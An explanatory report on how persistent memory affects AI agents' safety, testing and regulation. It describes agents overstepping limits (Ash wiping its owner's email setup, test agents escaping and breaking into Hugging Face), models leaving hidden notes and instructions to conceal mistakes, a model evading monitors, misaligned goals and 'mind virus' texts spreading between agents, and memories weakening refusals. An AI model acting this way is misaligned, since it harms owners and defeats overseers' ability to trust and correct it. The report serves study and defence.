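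Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. One agent, Ash, promised someone other than its owner that it would keep a password secret. That person then pressed Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so once the person agreed. The owner lost a working mail system, but the email remained on the provider's server. The next day, Ash published a post about the incident that drew the lesson "Nuclear options work". If an agent saved such a conclusion in a file loaded on every turn, it would carry a false lesson into all its later work.

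Agents in this study also passed text to each other, which can evidently spread caution as well as bad habits. Ash had a document of rules for managing a chat server, and when other agents asked about it, Ash shared the document and explained its purpose without being told to. In another case, one agent warned a second that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two worked out a shared safety policy.

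The study collected cases and did not estimate rates. It also gives reasons to doubt that these agents could have kept up a character on their own. Their memory between sessions was fairly unreliable, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely pursued a project without detailed human instructions. Better software and newer models may have since removed some of these limits.

### Ideas that change as agents pass them on

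In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how far an idea can spread between agents of this kind. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. To find texts that spread well, they had a language model write variations, scored each by how well it spread, and generated new variations from the best.

One of their tests used a chain of agents with files modeled on OpenClaw's. Two agents exchanged messages, and then the software wiped their contexts. The idea counted as transmitted only if the second agent had written it into its own files in a form likely to make that agent spread it again. The second agent then exchanged messages with a new one, and the chain continued this way for up to ten links.

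Some texts kept spreading just as well down the chain while the original idea faded. The table gives three examples.

| Idea at the start | What agents passed on later |
|---|---|
| AI systems have rights and moral standing | Each "mind" should treat the next one as real |
| AI is superior at choosing how to reach human goals | Keep the "protocol" running until humans supply goals |
| AI agents depend on American technology | AI agents depend on the Linux system they run on |

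Each agent reworded the message, which tended to make it milder. The message also blended with the default SOUL.md, which tells agents to be helpful. Claude Haiku 4.5 was especially unlikely to overwrite that file, so an existing character gives some protection against such messages.

A second test used a team of six coding agents, one of which had instructions to spread an idea by private message. In one run, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 switched from their assigned work to software for translating whale sounds. Harmful ideas spread less readily. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to a message about AI supremacy, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were not. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. The researchers consider the risk real but currently limited.

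The texts that evolved in these experiments often ended up sounding much like the Reddit personas, full of talk about consciousness, persistence and resonance, whatever idea they started from. This fits the prion reading, in which models already associate such language with ideas that spread. But the models may also have learned the association from the 2025 posts, which were public well before the experiments. Lopez notes that many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to end up in later models' training data.

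### How text can spread without a model aiming at it

According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, if each meeting passes on an idea with probability p, the idea tends to spread exponentially when agents meet more than 1/p others.

Suppose every agent meets ten new agents. A text that agents adopt in 20% of meetings gains two new adopters for each old one, and a text that they adopt in 10% gains one. Starting from a single agent each, the fifth round of meetings adds 32 adopters of the first text and one of the second. The first text then makes up 97% of the newest copies, although no agent compared the two. If the adoption rates were equal, any difference in spread would come from drift instead of selection.

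The same arithmetic applies when people copy the personas. If users save the ones that move them and delete the ones that bore them, mostly moving ones will survive. Users can also affect which model checkpoint stays available, as GPT-4o's return showed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the idea to whole societies, arguing that recommender systems and language models increasingly filter which ideas reach people and so could shift humanity's goals without any AI seizing control.

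When users choose which conversations to post, their selection can make a chatbot seem to want to survive. If a chatbot urged its user to spread its words in only one mystical conversation out of a thousand, those few conversations would still supply most of the posts that anyone sees, and a researcher reading Reddit might conclude that the chatbot is trying to reproduce. Lopez calls personas that spread through selection emergent parasites and those that try to spread agentic parasites, and thinks the emergent kind is more likely in most cases. Evidence for the agentic kind would have to come from a random sample of conversations, including ones with users who showed no interest in the subject. If the model still worked to preserve its character in that sample, and tried other methods when one failed, selection by users would be a poor explanation.

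### Goals handed on through shared notes

An agent could also deliberately store text to get something done later. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 20 scenarios. In the first session, a prompt gave the agent a bad goal it could not yet carry out, for example because it lacked a tool. In the second session, an agent with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task received the first agent's memory. In one scenario, the goal was to protect a user from herself by softening her emails, though she had asked the agent to send her exact words.

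The later agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first prompt had stated it explicitly, and in 18% when the prompt had described only the agent's values. It never did so without the misaligned prompt. Some notes still worked after 100 sessions of unrelated tasks. The most harmful notes tested over that many sessions lost their effect, in one case because a warning that the note was malicious was added during one of the sessions.

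These percentages show that an agent with no bad goal of its own may act on one it finds in its notes. They do not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied the bad goals and searched for prompts that produced the behavior. Das and colleagues distinguish this behavior from a mind virus, which includes the drive to spread. Their agents stored a goal only as a means of achieving it. An agent could therefore leave a note to its successors without caring whether it or its character survives.

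Das and colleagues cite two precedents outside such experiments: an early version of Claude that left hidden notes for future instances of itself, and OpenAI models that wrote unauthorized instructions into summaries of their own contexts, including instructions to conceal mistakes. The most serious case came in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents in separate test runs had left notes for one another on an improvised message board.

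*Interactive Alignment* (2026) interprets the reports on this incident as cultural transmission. Goals and information passed from run to run, though nothing in the reports suggests that the agents made full copies of themselves. An early agent posted its findings and a mistaken idea of how the task was graded, and later agents accepted both. Someone who examined only one later run could easily have blamed the model for an error it had read on the board.

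## Safety tests of a checkpoint whose memory is empty

In the Hugging Face incident, agents acted on what earlier runs had left behind. Most safety tests deliberately exclude such influences. A tester gives a checkpoint with an empty memory store a fixed set of requests and counts the failures, which makes results repeatable and comparisons between models fair. But a returning user talks to the same checkpoint with months of notes in its context, so the measured failure rate may not apply to that user.

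### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6 Astra

Developers usually report a new model's safety results in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests that gave the model some history.

| Test | What the model had to work with |
|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | Conversations modeled on difficult cases from real use |
| Self-harm and violence | Conversations in which the risk becomes clear only gradually, with and without warning signs from other chats |
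| Mental health simulations | A long exchange with a simulated user who reacts to the replies |
| Coding at OpenAI | More than 54,000 tasks from employees' coding sessions |
| Chained tasks | Earlier tasks in the same working environment |

The descriptions of the first and third tests don't mention whether the model had a memory summary like the one ChatGPT keeps about its users. The second test comes closest to using memory, because OpenAI ran it with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. But this safeguard has a much narrower purpose than personal memory. The results therefore don't show how notes about a user's job, family or moods affect the model.

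The chained tasks tested dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Each episode had an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and a final task. The limits on what the agent could do often changed without the user pointing this out. OpenAI found no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, rose from 8.6% of episodes with five related tasks to 19.7% with ten.

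Some of that increase would occur even if history had no effect, because more tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If OpenAI flagged an episode when any of its tasks contained a violation, and every task carried the same risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 1.3% per task and 14.3% over twelve. The observed 19.7% is higher, so earlier tasks may have made later ones riskier, though chance could also explain the difference. Separate rates for the first, fifth and tenth task would be more informative.

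OpenAI also gave the model a clock and a simulated time budget, which ranged from four minutes to one year. The rate at which the model tried to get around warnings stayed between 15.0% and 17.2%. This result has little bearing on memory, because a model with a simulated year to finish a task has not accumulated a year of notes.

### How far the real failure rate can be from the tested one

Let R(θ, m) be the share of requests on which a checkpoint with weights θ fails when its memory store contains m. A standard test estimates R(θ, ∅), where ∅ is an empty store. Users experience the average

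Σ P_θ(m) × R(θ, m),

where the sum runs over all memories and P_θ(m) is the share of requests that arrive with memory m.

Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% for 98% of users, the same as in the test, and 5% for the remaining 2%, who have certain histories. If everyone sends equally many requests, the overall rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%.

This overall rate is about twice the rate measured in the test. The 2% of users with long histories each face fifty times the tested risk, and they experience about half of all failures. The gap between the overall rate and the test's rate grows if these users use the chatbot more than others do. If each of them sends five times as many requests as other users, the overall rate is about 0.55%, and they experience 84% of the failures.

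P carries the subscript θ because the model's own replies help create the memories. Suppose a new checkpoint halves the failure rate in both groups, to 0.05% and 2.5%. Its warmer replies, however, encourage people to confide more, and the share with risky histories grows from 2% to 6%. With equal use, the overall rate becomes

0.94 × 0.05% + 0.06 × 2.5% = 0.197%,

almost the same as before. A developer who tried the new checkpoint on memories from the old one would have predicted 0.099%.

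Failure rates in real use can also be lower than in tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its challenging prompts don't represent average use, because it built those tests from cases that earlier models handled badly. According to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, treating the observed frequency as a calibrated probability and ignoring how severe the failures are.

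### Safeguards in long conversations

A long conversation can change a model's behavior even before anything enters the memory store. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged, without giving failure rates, that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the conversation grows. Since the weights stay fixed, this must mean that the training has less influence on the replies.

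Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced undesirable replies by 65–80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it did not give the starting rates. If the 50% is a relative increase, at most two thirds of responses in the suicide and self-harm tests were safe before the update. This doesn't contradict the earlier 95%, because OpenAI designed the new tests around especially hard cases, but it shows how much a reliability figure depends on the conversations tested.

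For its mental health simulations with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports the share of individual replies that comply with its policies, which can be much higher than the share of conversations with no violations. For example, if 99% of replies complied and failures were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 39% chance of containing at least one violation. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer conversations would contain a violation, but those that did would contain more of them.

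### How harmless memories can weaken refusals

The clearest evidence on stored memories comes from Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*. They gave chatbots the same harmful requests with and without memories of a user's ordinary life. Five memory systems each turned the conversation histories of ten invented users into notes on things like hobbies, routines and work, then retrieved three notes for each request. The table shows the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer, with the lowest and highest results among the memory systems.

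| Model | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 |

Harmful answers became more common in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. Guo and colleagues attribute this to "intent legitimation", in which harmless facts about a user make a harmful request seem justified. In one case, a chatbot with notes about a user's hikes treated a malicious request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

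Both conditions used the same prompt, which described the model as a personalized assistant, so an instruction to personalize cannot explain the difference. The amount of text cannot explain it either. When the researchers added conversations about one of five themes, such as loneliness, illness or money trouble, to the users' histories, harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request. For requests on other subjects, the rate stayed about the same or fell.

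Requests for private information were an exception. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave fewer harmful answers to them with four of the five memory systems than without memory. But the invented histories in this test contained no sensitive personal details, so the model had little to leak.

These percentages apply to deliberately harmful requests, which are a small part of what people ask. The models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, and newer ones may resist the effect, but DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of the five, had the largest increase. Notes on harmless tasks also made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, so the effect is less likely to be specific to this test.

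### Replies that are unsafe only for some users

A recipe for peanut butter cookies is harmless to most people but dangerous for Ana's son. Someone who grades the recipe without knowing about his allergy will mark it as safe. Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured this effect in *Safe for Whom?* (2026), using financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, graders who did not know the user's circumstances scored the advice 5 out of 7 for safety, while graders who knew them scored the same advice 3, or somewhat unsafe.

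Kempermann and colleagues then added context to the prompts. One version included facts that users said they would disclose, and another included facts that professionals considered relevant to safety. Neither fully closed the gap. A chatbot that remembers everything its users say might therefore still give unsuitable advice, because users may not mention the decisive fact or the chatbot may fail to act on it. The study was exploratory, but this problem affects any test that grades replies without considering who the user is.

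Other researchers have included information about the user in the test. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which contains requests whose answers may be harmful depending on the user's profile. *PSG-Agent* (2025) proposes a safeguard that builds a profile from a user's chat history and adjusts its safety criteria to match.

OpenAI also uses conversation history as a safeguard. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a separate model can write a short factual note called a safety summary. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only if a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. For example, a user might talk about wanting to hurt a coworker, then start a new chat the next day and ask about the coworker's daily schedule. The question would seem innocent without knowledge of the earlier chat.

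In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, these updates improved safe responses by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for accuracy. A mistake in a summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as dangerous.

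A note that a user is depressed might thus make the model more careful, or it might make a request for dangerous information seem understandable, as in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. OpenAI trained its model to respond to safety summaries with caution, whereas an ordinary memory system mainly encourages the model to personalize its help.

### Tests that bypass the product

Outside researchers often test a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to it. These requests usually contain only what the researchers put in them, without the developer's instructions, extra safeguards and user memories that a consumer app adds. Researchers can add notes to stand in for memories, but they rarely know how the product would have written, selected and arranged them.

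The independent evaluator Transluce compared models in consumer apps and through the API in its *Mental Health Evaluation* (2026), for which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions. Apart from banners with links to help, the models were generally no safer in the apps than through the API. This is some reassurance for researchers who have only API access. However, such a comparison covers the effects of memory only if the test accounts have a history, because a new account starts with an empty memory in the app too.

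Transluce also could not test older models such as GPT-4o in the apps, where most people had used them, because the apps no longer offered them. Through the API, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of simulated conversations, compared with 2% to 36% for the newest models. Nobody can now measure memory's effect on those figures in the original products unless the companies kept the old software along with the weights.

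Better access to deployed models would help safety testers. In a submission that Stanford HAI published, researchers responding to a request for comments asked regulators to require API access to the model versions that users talk to, and to appoint a trusted outside evaluator for mental health chatbots. To test memory, evaluators would need that access to include the rule for what gets written to memory and the retrieval system.

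A developer could give evaluators versions of a system with empty, short and long memories, just as evaluators sometimes get versions with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such tests of one checkpoint. An early version without the outer safeguards rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of biological orders, while versions with full production safeguards always refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without the outer safeguards.

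SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report. An evaluator with that schedule can't wait for a memory store to fill up, so the developer would have to supply existing memories or tools for creating new ones quickly.

### Capability limits measured without notes

Developers also test the most a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon, and choose safeguards accordingly. Testing a model without memory can underestimate its abilities. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Fable 5 improves its output by using its own notes. Even a modest gain can matter when a model is near a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more than half of the web tasks with ReasoningBank's notes, and half or fewer without them.

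OpenAI's appendix on dots uses the results for GPT-6 Astra itself to classify their abilities in biology and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, Astra already counts as Critical, the highest level, so better performance with notes could not change the classification. In biology, it counts as High, the level below. A dot that builds up useful notes over months might do better than the model did in its tests, and a developer would want to know whether it improves enough to reach Critical in biology.

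Evaluators could measure the effect of memory by letting an agent practice on some tasks, saving its notes, and then testing it on new tasks of the same type, where stored answers would not help. They would also have to decide how much practice to allow. If the agent's score is still rising after 100 tasks, they can infer that its limit is higher than that score, but not by how much.

### Ways to include memory in safety tests

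Simulated users are the most flexible option. Transluce used 157 of them and reused the same profiles with different models, which is impossible with real people. A developer could start 1,000 simulated users with empty memory stores, let each have 100 conversations with the complete product, and test the model with the resulting memories. Doing this for an old and a new checkpoint could reveal a change in P_θ(m), like the growth from 2% to 6% in the example above.

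The weakness of these simulations is that they rely on another language model to predict how people would react over months. Transluce checked its simulations against human labels and anonymized data from real conversations, but it is much harder to predict whether a lonely person will come to depend on a chatbot than to predict the wording of the next message.

Testers can replay real histories instead of inventing users. OpenAI simulated its coding agent, Codex, and found about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehavior with GPT-6 Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company cautions that its employees use the agent differently from its customers. Replay also relies on histories from an older model, which is why the prediction of 0.099% was wrong. It is therefore a good test of how a new model handles existing users on the day it replaces the old one, but a worse guide to what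 will happen a year later.

A simpler method is to save copies of memory stores and use them as a standard test set. For each copy, the tester sends the same request with and without the memory and compares the replies, which isolates the memory's effect. Repeating the test after every change to the model or the retrieval software would catch new problems. Testing copies of one user's store saved after a week, six months and two years would show whether the failure rate rises as the store ages.

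Testers have to break down the results by type of history. In the example, a random sample of 3,000 stores would include about 60 from the risky 2%. With one request per store, the tester should expect about three failures among those 60 and three among the other 2,940. The overall failure rate of 0.2% looks harmless, but the rate is 5% in the risky group and 0.1% in the rest. Because there are so few failures, the tester should check more stores from the suspicious group before drawing a conclusion.

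A developer can also reduce the risk by limiting what the write rule may save. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, Mem0, which stores fairly abstract notes, had the smallest increase in harmful answers for four of the five models. But a strict limit can exclude facts that protect the user, such as the allergy, and it does little about notes that seem entirely harmless, like those about hiking.

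Guo and colleagues tried adding a check before the reply instead of restricting the notes. The check looks for signs that the memories are making a harmful request seem legitimate, and has the model reconsider if it finds them. This made the model safer while preserving most of the benefits of personalization. Because the check runs only when the model answers, it can also work with notes saved before anyone thought of the problem.

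Resetting the memory returns the model to the condition in which the developer tested it. Deleting a user's whole store would be drastic, but the software could leave personal notes out of the context only when a classifier flags a request as dangerous, and still include safety summaries. The context would then show that a user had recently talked about suicide, but not that the user was a pharmacist with a plausible reason to ask about lethal doses. As a result, some pharmacists with good reasons would get less helpful answers.

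Monitoring after release covers histories that testers did not imagine. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behavior whenever it uses tools in the company's external deployment. To detect problems with memory, a monitor should also record the memory store's age, size and subjects, since an overall average could hide the risky 2%. However, monitoring finds failures only after they occur, and it can miss some. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to.

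These measures work best together. Simulations and saved stores can block a bad release, checks and selective resets limit the damage from problems those tests miss, and monitoring shows which histories to add to the next round of tests. If a developer could add only one test, comparing the model's behavior with and without saved memories would be a good choice, because it costs little and measures the effect that an empty-store test leaves out.

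### Privacy, cost and the number of possible histories

Privacy is the most serious objection to using real histories. A chatbot's notes may describe a user's health, debts and family, and removing names often isn't enough to make them anonymous. The user's consent also doesn't cover other people in the notes. If Ana donates her history, it will include the missed birthday dinner, which her sister never agreed to share.

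People with the most sensitive histories may also be the least likely to consent to their use in tests. If none of the 2% in the example took part, a test with real memories would yield 0.1%, the same misleading figure as a test with an empty memory. Developers can partly make up for the missing data with invented histories. They can also run tests on their own servers and share only the results, or give evaluators summaries of how people use the product. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information of this kind, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic.

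A store in which each of 200 notes is either present or absent has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, too many to test, but many of them will affect the model in nearly the same way. Guo and colleagues found that the match between the theme of the memories and the subject of the request mattered most. Their five themes and eight subjects make 40 combinations, which is far fewer to test.

If a model handles about 3,000 requests without a failure, developers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%. Testing all 40 combinations to that standard would take 120,000 requests. That is a large test, but Transluce's simulations contained more than a million messages. Developers could look for large effects with far fewer requests. If a model fails on 5% of requests with some type of history, a test of 60 requests has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

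The cost depends mostly on how much history the model has to process. Adding three 50-token notes to each of the 120,000 requests would add 18 million tokens in total. Histories as long as those in LongMemEval, at 115,000 tokens each, would add almost 14 billion. A developer could therefore run the full set with short notes on every new checkpoint and use long histories only for a smaller sample of the combinations where short notes had caused trouble.

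## European and American rules for systems that learn after release

Some developers will test their products with realistic memories only if a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices both have provisions for products that keep learning after release. It is unclear whether those provisions cover a chatbot with fixed weights and a growing memory.

Suppose Ana has a heart condition, and her clinic gives her a chatbot that its maker designed to advise patients on symptoms and medicines. In March she writes, "My chest feels tight. What should I do?" and the chatbot tells her to get urgent care. By September it has saved three notes:

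- "Takes warfarin," a blood thinner that Ana mentioned.
- "Dislikes being sent to the hospital," which she said after a long wait there.
- "Chest tightness is usually anxiety," the model's own guess after she felt tense before a job interview.

Ana sends the same message again, and this time the chatbot suggests a breathing exercise. The checkpoint is the same as in March.

Both sets of rules depend on what the maker intends a product to be used for. The provisions discussed below would usually not apply to a general chatbot with no intended medical purpose, even if people ask it about their health.

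### What the AI Act means by adaptiveness

Article 3(1) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, infers from its input how to generate outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes adaptiveness as self-learning capabilities that let a system's behavior change during use. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) add that an adapted system may produce "different results from the previous system for the same inputs".

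The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so Ana's chatbot is an AI system whether or not it counts as adaptive. The question matters for high-risk systems, which carry extra duties and include many medical devices. Two provisions apply specifically to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, but the Act does not define that phrase.

Article 15(4) requires developers to design these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also mitigate any loops that remain. Ana's third note would be an example if the model attributes chest pain to anxiety more readily in women than in men, because the system stored the model's guess and relied on it in the September reply.

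This kind of loop needs no selection signal, so in that respect the Act covers more than the four conditions do. But the Act covers only biased outputs. Ana's second note could also lead to dangerous reassurance, and the Act is unclear on whether telling a patient what she wants to hear counts as bias.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires another after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documentation for the first assessment. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. That could include a chatbot that handles chest pain differently after six months of notes, although the recital also refers to changes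 in the algorithm, which suggests something closer to retraining.

### Locked algorithms and change plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar distinction in a 2019 discussion paper on medical software. The agency called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behavior through a defined learning process, so the same input can produce different outputs before and after a change. The AI devices the FDA had authorized by then were typically locked.

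The FDA now uses predetermined change control plans to allow for devices that change. In the plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, according to Ropes & Gray's (2024) summary of the guidance that the FDA finalized in December 2024. For example, a company whose software finds tumors in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the retrained version only if it misses no more tumors than before.

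In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to state whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between clinics or patients. A plan can therefore cover changes that affect only one patient, but this does not settle whether a new note counts as a change to the device.

### Whether a note is input or learning

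The Commission and the FDA both compare a system's outputs for the same input, so the result depends on what counts as input. In the first section's notation, the chatbot's reply to Ana is f(θ, x, m), where θ is the weights, x is her message and m is the notes.

On what we can call the input reading, m is part of the input, along with x. The September input was Ana's message plus three notes, and the March checkpoint would have treated that input the same way, so the chatbot is locked. Similarly, dosing software gives different answers for patients of different weights, but we wouldn't say it learns from the weight a nurse types in. Because a chatbot's replies vary at random, "the same result" has to mean the same probabilities of each reply. Otherwise hardly any chatbot would be locked, even without memory.

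On the learning reading, the memory store m is part of the product, like the weights θ, and the input is only what Ana typed. She asked the same question twice and got different advice because of what had happened in between. The Commission's guidelines slightly support this reading because they list memory and storage devices among a system's components. But that passage is about hardware and does not imply that everything on a storage device is part of the system.

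Both readings have absurd consequences when taken to an extreme. If stored memory is merely input, someone could say the same of the weights, which are also a file that the software loads before it computes a reply, and then even retraining would not count as learning. If saving memories counts as learning, any program that saves a user's preferred font size would be a learning system.

A more useful test is what the write rule does. The guidelines describe adaptive systems as able to learn automatically, discover new patterns, or identify relationships in data beyond their original training. Copying "Takes warfarin" from a message does none of this, but the note about anxiety fits the description because the model inferred a relationship between Ana's symptom and her mood and stored it as a rule for later replies. The note about hospitals falls in between. If the chatbot also kept shared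 notes on which advice had worked for other patients, as some agents do for their tasks, it would be very hard to deny that the product was learning.

Drawing the line at the write rule is an interpretation that appears in neither the Act nor the FDA's 2019 paper. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

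A list of codes added by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, points toward the input reading. The codes cover the kinds of AI that an assessment body is competent to examine. "AI systems that learn from their environment" appear in a group that excludes generative AI, which has its own code. The drafters apparently did not think of chatbots as typical learning systems. However, the list only sorts assessors by expertise, so it is weak evidence about the meaning of Articles 15 and 43.

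The table shows how each reading would affect Ana's chatbot once the high-risk rules apply to it.

| Rule | If the notes are input | If the product learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | The duty on feedback loops does not apply | The provider must limit loops like the one through the anxiety note |
| AI Act, Article 43(4) | New notes do not change the system | New notes change the system, but need no new assessment if the provider planned and documented such changes |
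| FDA's 2019 categories | Locked | Adaptive |
| FDA change plan | Unnecessary for new notes | Could cover new notes within stated limits |

Even if memory counted as input rather than learning, the provider of a high-risk system would still have to account for it. The EU AI Act requires all high-risk systems to stay accurate and robust throughout their life, and providers must monitor them after release. Recital 155 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) mentions systems that continue to "learn" as one reason for this monitoring, but the duty also covers high-risk systems that do not.

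A provider can limit how notes may change a chatbot's replies, even though it can't list every future note in its documentation. For Ana's chatbot, it could specify that notes may affect tone, reminders and warnings about medicines, but may never make the advice on chest pain less urgent. It could test this limit by comparing replies with and without notes. The same limit could go into the European documentation and an American change plan, and it would have ruled out the September reply. Writing the limit down is sensible even for a company that favors the input reading, because a regulator may disagree.

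### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and digital mental health devices a year later. In August 2026, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper indicates how the FDA might approach memory, but it is not guidance and proposes no change of policy.

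Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the FDA as wanting to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured", rather than the underlying model alone. Such a test would include the write rule and the retrieval software, but the principle would not determine how full the memory store should be. Every patient's store is empty on the day of release, so a manufacturer could test the complete product with no notes and still claim to have followed the principle.

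Other parts of the paper make that harder to defend. The possible tests include checking whether a device avoids giving too much reassurance, sends patients to urgent care when they need it, and stays reliable in long conversations. The FDA would also judge conversations by how they realistically unfold, because a chat that begins with general information can end up directing what a patient does. It would be natural to apply the same reasoning to months of notes, but that is an interpretation.

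According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the FDA expects these devices to change after release in three ways: the manufacturer updates or retrains them, the model continues to evolve, or the outside company that supplies the model updates it. Changes to prompts and other components can also alter a device, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A retrieved note becomes part of the prompt, so changes to memory could count too.

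Existing quality rules may miss such changes. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a design change after release triggers new verification, but a generative AI device may change without any separate modification. For example, the advice from Ana's chatbot changed although no engineer altered the design.

The FDA is considering three kinds of monitoring. Manufacturers could repeat the original benchmark tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift in performance. Repeating the benchmark with an empty memory store would miss the problem, because it would test the chatbot as it was when Ana used it in March. Clinicians would probably notice the dangerous reply in September, but they would need to see the notes to find out what caused it.

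The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring such devices to market, argues that it should, because a study before release captures only one version of a product and one group of patients. This argument is somewhat persuasive for memory, since real users' memory stores fill up only through use. But patients would bear the risk until monitoring revealed a problem, so the argument is much weaker where a wrong answer could be fatal. Lenz also reports that the FDA has been reluctant to make this kind of exchange in practice.

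Companies have few precedents to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no generative AI device that the FDA appeared to have authorized. A patient-facing application from RecovryAI did receive a breakthrough designation, which can speed up review, in March 2026. Innolitics, however, counts UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a generative AI device. The two sources may define the term differently, because Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol.

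The comment period ended on October 19, 2026. The FDA received hundreds of responses, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### Which European duties apply in late 2026

Neither of the Act's provisions on continued learning affects Ana's chatbot yet. The July amendment postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas of use such as employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment does not name the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but it also postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 43(4) has nothing to apply to until those rules take effect.

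The Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, as the law firm Cobalt points out, so the chatbot's maker must ensure that Ana knows she is talking to an AI system. The amendment also lets developers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to find and correct harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". This permission covers loops like the one through Ana's third note, whether or not the system continues to learn, but developers don't have to look for such biases.

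Article 15(4) may also matter less in medicine than its wording suggests. The amendment requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit the Act's requirements because product laws already give equivalent protection. Article 15 is one of the requirements it may limit. A separate proposal would make the medical device rules the main framework for medical devices that use AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

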